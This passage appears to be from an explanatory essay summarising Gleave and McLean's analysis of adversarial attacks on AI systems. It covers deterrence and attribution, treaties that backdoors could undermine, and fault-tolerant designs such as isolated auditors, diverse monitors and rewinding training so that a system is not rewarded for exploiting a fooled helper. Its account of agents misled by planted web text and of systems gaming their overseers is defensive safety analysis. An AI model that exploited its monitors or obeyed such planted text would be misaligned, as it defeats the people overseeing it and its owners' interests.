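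Greater intelligence may not end vulnerability to adversarial attacks. People evolved among others who tried to deceive them, and most are good at noticing deception. Yet cults have persuaded some members to give up their possessions, their freedom and even their lives. Gleave and McLean suggest that people may have adversarial examples of their own, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way we can inspect a neural network.

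An AI system with human judgement could be easier to manipulate than a person, because an attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of approaches on it and restart it after each one. A con artist gets one chance with each victim, who will remember a clumsy attempt.

A system that keeps learning could detect that someone is exploiting it and adapt. Gleave and McLean think this may be easier than resisting every attack from the start, but they warn that continued learning also gives attackers influence over the system's training data.

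If nobody solves adversarial robustness, alignment won't be enough to make an AI system safe. A state, perhaps using its own AI systems, could trick an aligned system into acting against its owners' interests, and so could a hostile AI system. Gleave and McLean worry less about the direct damage from a tricked system than about its inability to keep dangerous systems in check.

### Deterrence without knowing the attacker

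Countries that can't block an attack may try to deter it by threatening to retaliate. Gleave and McLean think this could produce a stand-off like mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. Countries would mostly limit themselves to spying, which is less likely to provoke a response, and to narrow sabotage such as Stuxnet.

Retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked. Suppose a country could gain g from an attack, and retaliation would cost it r. Let a be the chance that the victim blames this country if it attacks, and b the chance that the victim blames it for someone else's attack if it doesn't. The threat deters the country only if

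(a − b) × r > g

A satellite can usually detect where a missile came from, so a country is very likely to be blamed if it attacks and very unlikely to be blamed if it doesn't. If an attack would gain the country $1 billion, a threat of slightly more than $1 billion of damage is then enough to deter it. If the chance of blame is instead 30% when the country attacks and 10% when it doesn't, the threatened damage has to exceed $5 billion. Harsher threats are also more dangerous when attribution is poor, because the victim is more likely to carry them out against the wrong country.

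Attacks on AI systems could be even harder to attribute than ordinary hacking. If text on a public website misleads an agent, anyone could have written it, and the agent's owner may never notice the attack. Fooling an AI model can take one person a few minutes, so there could be far more potential attackers than the few countries that have nuclear missiles. Criminals and small groups may also have no territory or industry for a state to retaliate against. Gleave and McLean therefore regard this kind of stand-off as unstable.

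In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a different kind of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would hold back from seeking a decisive advantage through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage any attempt, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres.

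This threat aims to stop a project before it succeeds, so rivals don't need to work out who carried out an earlier attack. Nor do they need AI models to be easy to fool, since even a perfectly robust model needs chips and electricity. But they do need to know how far the project has advanced, which is a serious weakness. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show what it is training or whether its researchers have found a much more efficient method. Rivals who underestimate the project will act too late, and those who overestimate it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, but states would have to admit inspectors to some of their most secret facilities.

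### A decisive lead or an agreement

One AI system might instead get so far ahead that it could defend itself against all the others. Gleave and McLean think this might be better than constant conflict, although it would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Several developers could also jointly build a single system meant to balance their interests. Gleave and McLean compare this to the Baruch Plan, a proposal, never adopted, to give the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology and the power to punish even permanent members of the Security Council.

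A lead in capability might not provide much safety if robustness is impossible. KataGo was far stronger at Go than the adversary that beat it. Being more intelligent wouldn't stop weaker opponents from fooling a leading system, so it would have to use its advantage to keep attackers away, for example by controlling access to computing power or detecting attacks early. A decisive lead would also be harder to reach under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, which is designed to prevent one.

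The remaining possibility is something like an arms control treaty, which most AI systems and their owners have reason to negotiate because they would lose from a conflict. Gleave and McLean suggest that AI systems could go further than countries can, by making themselves provably unable to attack other signatories. Those signatories would need to verify the change. Inspecting the finished model may not be enough, because backdoors can in theory be undetectable, so they might have to supervise the change as it happened.

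Gleave and McLean expect a bad outcome if there is no deterrence, dominant system or agreement, because conflict usually destroys more than anyone gains. They see some chance that conflict between AI systems would mostly transfer wealth from one side to the other, which would do less damage than conventional war.

None of these arrangements would make AI systems robust. A LessWrong commenter noted that "cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited" are easy to confuse, and that the essay's definition of a solution depends on the difference. Systems protected only by a treaty or a threat can still be exploited, and the protection ends when someone breaks the treaty or stops believing the threat.

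### Designs that tolerate a fooled model

Gleave and McLean were most enthusiastic about fault-tolerant alignment, which doesn't require robust models. It means designing the training and supervision of AI systems so that they stay safe even when some of the models are fooled. Gleave and McLean compare robustness research to fixing the bugs in a program, and fault tolerance to restricting what the program is allowed to do. They considered fault tolerance highly neglected and plausibly tractable, whereas robustness had received a great deal of attention for modest progress. In his LessWrong replies, Gleave went further, saying he thought robustness was largely intractable.

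One of the essay's design principles is to isolate any helper that doesn't need to provide the training signal. The system in training shouldn't be able to query that helper, and developers shouldn't use its results for training. This keeps an audit informative, but developers have to resist using the audit to guide their next attempt.

Another is to use several helpers of different kinds, so that at least one is likely to flag an unsafe system. If three helpers each miss 10% of unsafe systems and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of unsafe systems get past all three. If half of each helper's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about 5% do. Adversarial examples often work on more than one model, so three similar helpers may be little better than one. Gleave and McLean recommend combining methods that work differently, such as testing a system's behaviour and studying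 its internal workings.

Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize against the helper. They can start with a system that imitates people and choose the best of a few of its answers, instead of training indefinitely for a higher score. In the earlier example, choosing among ten answers picked a badly overrated one only 1% of the time. In research the essay cites, this method performed about as well as ordinary training against a reward model and stayed closer to the original system. Choosing among a very large number of answers each time takes too much computation, though another model might learn to produce the chosen answers directly.

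Developers could also rewind training. They would train the system for a while, let people correct the helper's mistakes, then return the system to an earlier saved version and train it again with the corrected helper. The new version never receives a reward for exploiting the mistakes people have found, which addresses Gleave's worry about lasting harm from temporary errors. The helper no longer has to be right the first time, as long as the same trick doesn't keep fooling it. A large difference between the two versions of the system may also reveal a mistake that people missed. Gleave expected rewinding to need much more human feedback than ordinary training, and suggested using the extra feedback required to measure how severe the robustness tax is.

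All these designs have drawbacks. Isolation discards information that could improve the system, several different helpers cost more than one, and limited training gives up some performance. Like the software restrictions on AI agents in an earlier section, they limit what a fooled model can do partly by limiting all models. A developer in a close race may skip them, particularly if the current helper seems to be working.

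Public funding for fault tolerance has the advantage of being useful whether robustness comes late or never. It would lose much of its value only if someone solved robustness before transformative AI, which Gleave and McLean thought unlikely. If Greenblatt is right that companies will improve human feedback for commercial reasons, some of this work will happen without public money, and funders could concentrate on tasks too complex for people to check.

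The two kinds of research also support each other. Even a fault-tolerant design needs a component that people can trust, such as the final check on whether to stop a training run. Gleave and McLean point out that a small core is easier to secure than a whole complex system, so robustness research might do more good by concentrating on that core.
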